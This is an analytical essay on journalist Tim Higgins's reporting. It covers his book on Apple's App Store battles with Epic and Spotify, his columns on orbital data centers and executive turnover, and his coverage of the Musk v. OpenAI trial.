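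The second part of the argument is about how Apple defends those rules. Bruce Sewell, its former top lawyer, had an annual budget of nearly $1 billion. He compared his approach to sailing close to the wind, reasoning that a company gains an advantage by accepting more legal risk than its rivals. Apple lost its fights over e-book prices and Irish taxes. Higgins reasonably asks how many other fights it avoided by scaring people off, but nobody can know the number.

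Spotify, an Apple rival, got around that defense. In 2016 it submitted an update that removed subscriptions from its iPhone app and added a button to get upgrade information by email. Apple rejected the update and accused Spotify of wanting "special treatment". Talks with the Federal Trade Commission were unsuccessful, so Spotify went to Brussels. There it presented a test on Android that had imposed restrictions like Apple's on some users but not others. Significantly fewer of the restricted users upgraded, iClarified reports.

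Spotify designed that test and wanted this result, but comparing two groups of users still provides better evidence than a complaint. The European Commission eventually fined Apple €1.8 billion. It had determined that the restrictions cut Spotify's revenue from the app by at least 20%, according to Thurrott's *New Book to Detail War Against the Apple Tax*.

Higgins still uses anonymous sources where there are no documents. Thurrott repeats a claim by a lawyer close to the European Commission that Cook's meeting with Margrethe Vestager, the competition commissioner, was "widely known in Brussels as the worst tech meeting to ever occur". The lawyer added that "people say" it was ugly. This is gossip, and it deserves about as much trust as the account of the Cook phone call.

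In an interview that Elmer-DeWitt quoted in *The WSJ's Tim Higgins tells his 'iWar' on Apple story*, Higgins called the challengers "new lords" who stage a Boston Tea Party against Apple's role as "the gateway to the digital world". He does not present these billionaires as victims. He writes that the fight was a matter of principle for both Sweeney and Cook, and that Cook's executives thought their opponents wanted special deals. His vocabulary still leans toward the challengers, because he uses words that Apple's critics would choose, such as "tax", "siege" and "empire", where Apple would say "commission" and "store".

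Higgins expects Apple's power to last for some time. The description of California Sun's podcast interview *Tim Higgins on the battle to take down Apple* (2025) raises the possibility that artificial intelligence will displace the smartphone altogether. Musk had sued Apple on the grounds that its App Store policies harmed his AI company, xAI. In an episode from the same month as the interview, listed on ivy.fm's *Podcast appearances and mentions of Tim Higgins*, Higgins said the lawsuit showed why AI was unlikely to make smartphones irrelevant soon. Musk probably would not have sued if he expected the App Store to stop mattering.

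### What reviewers made of it

Kirkus Reviews called the book "lively". Penguin's author page quotes Jonathan Moules of the Financial Times, who found it "highly readable" and thought it exposed "the ugly details of Apple's rise to power". Publishers choose favorable quotations, so this one doesn't show whether Moules had reservations.

The most useful criticism comes from a reader on Goodreads who thought the internal documents were the heart of the book and did not recall seeing most of them in the press. The same reader found much of the first half familiar and the subtitle misleading, because WeChat had little to do with the rebellion and Musk "even less". Another reader thought the book should have been about half as long, and a third praised Higgins for not taking sides.

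Kirkus gives Musk a bigger role. After the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, Apple removed Parler, a social media app popular with conservatives. Musk later took up the argument that large technology companies controlled speech as well as markets, and Higgins credits him with managing to "frame Apple's power in terms that resonated beyond the business". Both readings can be right, since Musk may have changed how the public saw the dispute without taking much part in it. If so, the subtitle names him ahead of Spotify more because of his fame than because of his part in the story.

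### After the book

Higgins calls the last stage of the Epic case "losing by winning". Apple responded to the 2021 order by allowing links to outside payment pages, but charged a commission of up to 27% on purchases made there. On a $12.99 subscription, that saves the developer 39 cents compared with Apple's usual commission, and card processing fees would use up the savings. In April 2025 Gonzalez Rogers found that Apple had willfully violated her order and barred it from taking any commission on such purchases. *Fortnite* soon returned to the App Store, and Spotify added links to its website.

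Apple argues that it could not be in contempt of court for charging a commission because the order never mentioned commissions. It also objects that the order covers every developer even though Epic never brought a class action, according to reports collected in *Apple Asks Supreme Court to Review Epic Ruling* (Tsai, 2026).

The Supreme Court agreed on 30 June 2026 to hear the appeal (Constantin, 2026, *Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal over App Store contempt finding*) and has set the argument for 11 January 2027. The federal government wants the justices to reverse the contempt ruling (Mendes, 2026, *DoJ urges SCOTUS to reverse contempt ruling over App Store commission*). *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal* (Levytam, 2026) also lists Spotify and Microsoft among Epic's supporters. For now, developers in the United States pay Apple nothing on purchases made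 through outside links, according to *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers* (Indie Tooling, 2026).

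## The column, the podcast and the Musk v. OpenAI trial

Higgins became a columnist sometime between August 2020, when the Journal gave him the Apple beat, and 2024, when he wrote the commentary on Musk's politics that earned him an honorable mention from SABEW. He was still writing the column in May 2026.

The Journal had given this kind of job to a car journalist before. In 2018 it chose John Stoll, who had been its global automotive editor in Detroit. According to the announcement, reprinted in *Stoll named WSJ's business columnist* (Roush, 2018), Stoll would report to the business editor and the editor of a new section, so he would have the same bosses as the reporters.

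Unlike a beat reporter, who has to find things out first, a columnist can start from what others have found, say what he thinks it means, and put himself in the story. Higgins does all three in his column on the OpenAI trial. He credits a colleague, Berber Jin, with the news about OpenAI's revenue, compares the company's chief executive with two other founders, and ends with a stranger he overheard in a bar.

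In February 2025 he and Christopher Mims, the Journal's technology columnist, also started *Bold Names*, which AbeBooks describes as a weekly interview podcast with top business leaders. The guests make most of the predictions, so a forecast about AI on the show usually comes from an executive with something to sell.

### Executives, superintelligence and data centers in orbit

In the summer of 2025 Higgins wrote a column about the turnover among Musk's executives, a subject he knew well from *Power Play*. Two months later The Irish Times (2025) reported a wave of senior departures from Musk's companies, which it blamed on his relentless demands and political activism. At xAI, his AI company, the chief financial officer and the general counsel had left within a week of each other after short stints.

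The departures continued in March 2026, when another xAI co-founder, Guodong Zhang, left and Musk announced that the company "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026). Higgins had identified a real pattern, but Musk's statement makes it harder to interpret. A count of departures doesn't show whether people left because they were exhausted or disliked the boss's politics, or because the boss wanted a different company.

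In July 2025 Higgins wrote about "humanist superintelligence", an idea of Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division. Four months later Suleyman published his own statement of the idea, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025). He defines superintelligence as AI that goes far beyond human performance, and says the most important question of our time is probably "what kind of AI does the world really want?" Suleyman, who is also in the business of building superintelligence, hopes it can stay humanist. Higgins's column explains the idea to Journal readers, but that doesn't mean he shares this hope.

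Higgins's own judgments are easier to see in his mid-November 2025 column, *Tech moguls want to build data centers in outer space*. He begins by calling the mood around AI "frothy" and saying that the excitement is now headed for the Moon. He then describes the plans, which Slashdot's *More Tech Moguls Want to Build Data Centers in Outer Space* quotes at length. Google intended to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027. The chipmaker Nvidia had a partnership with a startup called Starcloud. Jeff Bezos, who owns the rocket company Blue Origin, expected orbital data centers to cost less than those on the ground within a couple of decades. Musk had suggested that he was four or five years from launching enough satellites to supply 100 gigawatts of solar power.

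The case for going into orbit is that AI will eventually need more electricity than people can conveniently generate on Earth. Solar panels in the right orbit get sunlight without clouds or nights, and there are no neighbors to object. ("In space, no one can hear the Nimbys scream," Higgins writes.) Higgins concludes that the economics "don't make sense" now but might in a decade or so. He relies for that forecast on Phil Metzger, a former NASA researcher now at the University of Central Florida. He also quotes Metzger describing himself as a space enthusiast who had long been looking for a business case, which helps readers judge how much to discount the forecast.

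The column also makes, or at least repeats, a mistake. It lists among the advantages of orbit that "demands for cooling could also be cut because of the vacuum of space". Several Slashdot readers correctly objected that a vacuum makes cooling harder. Air or water carries heat away from a computer on the ground, but in orbit there is neither, so the heat can only leave as radiation. One reader supplied the figures needed to work out what that involves.

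A black surface at 27°C radiates about 460 watts per square meter. Sunlight near the Earth delivers about 1,370 watts per square meter, and a panel that converts a fifth of it produces about 274 watts of electricity. Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so every square meter of solar panel needs about 0.6 square meters of radiator, kept out of the sun.

| Power of the data center | Solar panels | Radiators (one side) |
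|---|---|---|
| 1 megawatt | 3,650 square meters | 2,170 square meters |
| 100 gigawatts | 365 square kilometers | 217 square kilometers |

Radiators that shed heat from both sides could be half that size, and hotter ones could be smaller still. Cooling therefore doesn't rule out the idea, though some of the readers thought it did. But the radiators are a large extra structure to launch, which adds to the cost.

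Higgins's overall judgment has held up better than the sentence about cooling. By June 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had applied for permission to launch a million satellites and planned to test an orbital data center by 2028, according to Axios' *How data centers in space could become a reality* (2026). The experts Axios consulted thought the project was more complicated than its promoters suggested but increasingly doable.

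### The trial

Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, gave it $38 million and left its board three years later. He sued the company, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, on 5 August 2024 for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. "It is not okay to steal a charity," he told the jury in Oakland on 28 April 2026, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk Testifies He's Suing OpenAI to Stop Altman's 'Looting'* (2026). OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had supported a for-profit subsidiary from early on and objected only after OpenAI became a successful competitor to xAI (KTVU's *Live updates*). On 18 May, after about two hours, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims the same day, as reported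 in OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and said he would appeal, according to PBS.

Higgins's column on the case appeared at the beginning of May, after the opening arguments and Musk's testimony but before Altman took the stand.

### Altman as the next Musk or the next Kalanick

*The lore of Sam Altman is being tested like never before* (Higgins, 2026) starts from a famous remark by the investor Paul Graham, who wrote that you could drop Altman on an island full of cannibals "and come back in five years and he'd be ...". Higgins takes the remark as showing how people in Silicon Valley saw Altman, and adds that the cannibals are now at the gate.

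Graham's remark predates Altman's success. Fortune (2023) traces it to a 2008 post about fundraising, in which Graham presented Altman as someone who would succeed with or without investors. Altman was then running Loopt, a startup he sold in 2012 for roughly $43 million, and he told an interviewer that he had walked away "pretty unhappy". This timing helps Higgins's case that the lore about Altman is independent of his record. But it also makes the remark weak evidence about whether Altman can run OpenAI, a company that could not do without investors, who had recently valued it at $852 billion.

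Higgins then suggests that Altman may become "the Musk of his era", a founder who got through terrible difficulties and proved everyone wrong, or end up like Travis Kalanick, the talented Uber co-founder who fell amid scandals before the company went public.

The comparison works well for Altman's legacy but less well for OpenAI's future. Uber's investors forced Kalanick out in 2017, and the company went public without him two years later. The column is partly for people who want to know whether OpenAI will go public, and an investor could find Kalanick's story reassuring because it shows that a company can survive losing a founder people distrust.

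Higgins leaves out a closer precedent. In November 2023 OpenAI's own board fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. It took him back within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. The episode shows distrust of Altman among people who worked with him, and also why he is so hard to remove. The Tesla and Uber examples are less informative on both points.

Higgins uses a small scene from the day of the opening arguments to show that Altman is losing control of events. Altman was supposed to be at an Amazon event in San Francisco to celebrate a deal, but he was in court across the bay, so the audience saw a video in which he said, "my schedule got taken away from me." The Associated Press' *Musk and Altman show up for opening statements in trial* (2026) quotes the same message and reports that Amazon and OpenAI announced an expanded partnership at the event.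 The scene supports the opposite conclusion about as well, because OpenAI got its deal while its chief executive was in court.

The business evidence is more serious. Higgins writes that the rival AI company Anthropic was taking market share and that, by Jin's account, OpenAI had missed its own revenue targets. He includes the response of OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, who said the company felt it was "beating our plan at the highest level". Both statements could be true if OpenAI had more than one set of targets, but Higgins doesn't settle whether they are.

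Directly after that exchange, the column discloses in one sentence that News Corp, which owns the Journal, has a content-licensing partnership with OpenAI. The Journal's owner therefore has a commercial interest in a company whose leadership Higgins is assessing. The column gives no sign that this softened him, since it is harder on Altman than on Musk. But the disclosure omits the deal's value and terms, so readers can't tell how big the conflict of interest is.

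### Tesla in 2008, told again

The middle of the column is about Musk. Higgins recalls that in 2008 some Tesla board members questioned having him as chief executive, and that the struggling company could easily have become a battery-pack supplier. "Yet Musk muscled through," Higgins writes, "and his lore was born."

This is close to the story Higgins set out to correct in *Power Play*. A column is too short to cover Straubel's battery cells. Higgins may also be describing the legend more than vouching for it, since he calls all of it "lore". Still, a reader who knows only the column would conclude that stubbornness saved Tesla, and would look for the same quality in Altman.

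Comparing founders this way has another weakness. Musk is the encouraging example because Tesla survived, but plenty of stubborn founders went bankrupt. The column gives readers no way to tell in advance which stubborn founders will succeed.

Higgins quotes a juror who called Musk a "world-class jerk" in a questionnaire, and says Musk sometimes came across on the stand as thin-skinned. But he thinks an element of wonder protects Musk's reputation, a view he bases partly on his own experience as a driver. He writes that the Tesla Model Y "drives like a bird-dog in the hunt", and that Altman's record for changing the world is "less obvious".

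That is the hardest judgment in the column to accept. The Associated Press credits ChatGPT, which OpenAI released under Altman in late 2022, with starting the AI boom that pushed the stock market to record highs. The judgment is easier to defend if Higgins means that people can admire a car or a rocket without worrying that it will take their jobs. He adds that Altman has come to personify AI, which some people welcome and others find worrisome.

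### What a founder's reputation explains

Higgins concludes that the "enduring risk for OpenAI" is the concern that Altman can't be trusted, and that Musk had already won in many ways by spending two years calling him "Scam Altman".

This looked like the right thing to watch during the trial. About a week after the column, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) noted that nobody had produced a smoking-gun document, and quoted Gonzalez Rogers saying the trial "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe".

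The jury then decided the case on whether Musk had sued in time. KTVU gives the time limits as two to three years. Musk sued in August 2024, so even under the longer limit he was too late if the time had started running before August 2021. Microsoft had been investing in OpenAI since 2019. Musk's credibility could still have mattered, because the jurors may have had to decide whether they believed him about what he knew and when. But they did not have to decide whether Altman had betrayed anybody. Higgins mentions that some legal scholars thought Musk would probably lose, but he does not mention the deadline.

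He also passes over what Musk was asking for. The column says that the damages could exceed $180 billion and that Musk's stakes might be as much about hubris as money. Fortune (2026) puts the figure at $150 billion and adds that Musk wanted the money to go to a charitable trust and the court to unwind OpenAI's for-profit structure. Even the lower sum is almost 4,000 times what he had given. But a claim of unjust enrichment is based on what the defendants gained, so the size of the demand follows from OpenAI's growth and is weak evidence of Musk's ego. The proposed restructuring would have affected everyone with a stake in the company, whatever they thought of either man.

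The verdict did not settle the larger dispute, and the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* treats the core question of the case as unanswered. OpenAI began as a nonprofit that promised to develop AI safely, openly and for everyone's benefit, and in 2025 it had more than $20 billion in revenue. Even if Altman is perfectly honest, the company could have drifted from its mission, because a business that needs so much capital has to satisfy its investors.

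Aronoff (2026), in *Sam Altman's Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, argues that it suits technology executives when the public discusses their opinions and moral character instead of how to regulate their companies. She was not writing about Higgins, but her objection applies to his column, which covers investors, rivals, a judge and a jury and never mentions regulation. In his defense, he was writing for business readers about whether Altman should take OpenAI public. Altman's character matters a great deal to them, and it matters more when the law leaves so much to his discretion, which is also a fair reason to want more law.

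Events since the trial partly support Higgins. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Elon Musk and Sam Altman are accusing each other of scamming investors* that the two companies launched competing AI models a day apart in July 2026, and that Musk and Altman were soon trading these accusations. Musk's campaign outlasted his lawsuit, but it is unclear whether it has cost OpenAI any money. A quarrel on social media is poor evidence that investors have changed their minds.

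### His views on AI risk

The "risk" in the trial column is a risk to OpenAI and its owners. Higgins takes no position there on whether advanced AI could get out of human control or on how much work it will eliminate. In the column on orbital data centers, he is skeptical about the money and the timetable, and he attributes to Musk the prediction that computers will one day use most of the sun's power.

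The fear about AI in Higgins's trial column comes from a man he overheard in a bar near Altman's home. Higgins was going over the day's events when he heard the man, whom he calls a "tech bro", telling the bartender about his worries over AI and job security. "Sam Altman," the man said, "he's actually Satan."

Higgins presents this as an echo of the distrust he has been describing, but the man in the bar was worried about work, not about whether Altman had misled Musk or OpenAI's investors. Sarah Kreps, who studies technology policy at Cornell University, made a similar point about the trial as a whole. She told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it had exposed a "broader disconnect" between the people building AI and those who will have to live and work with it. If she is right, a more trustworthy chief executive would do little to ease the man's worry.
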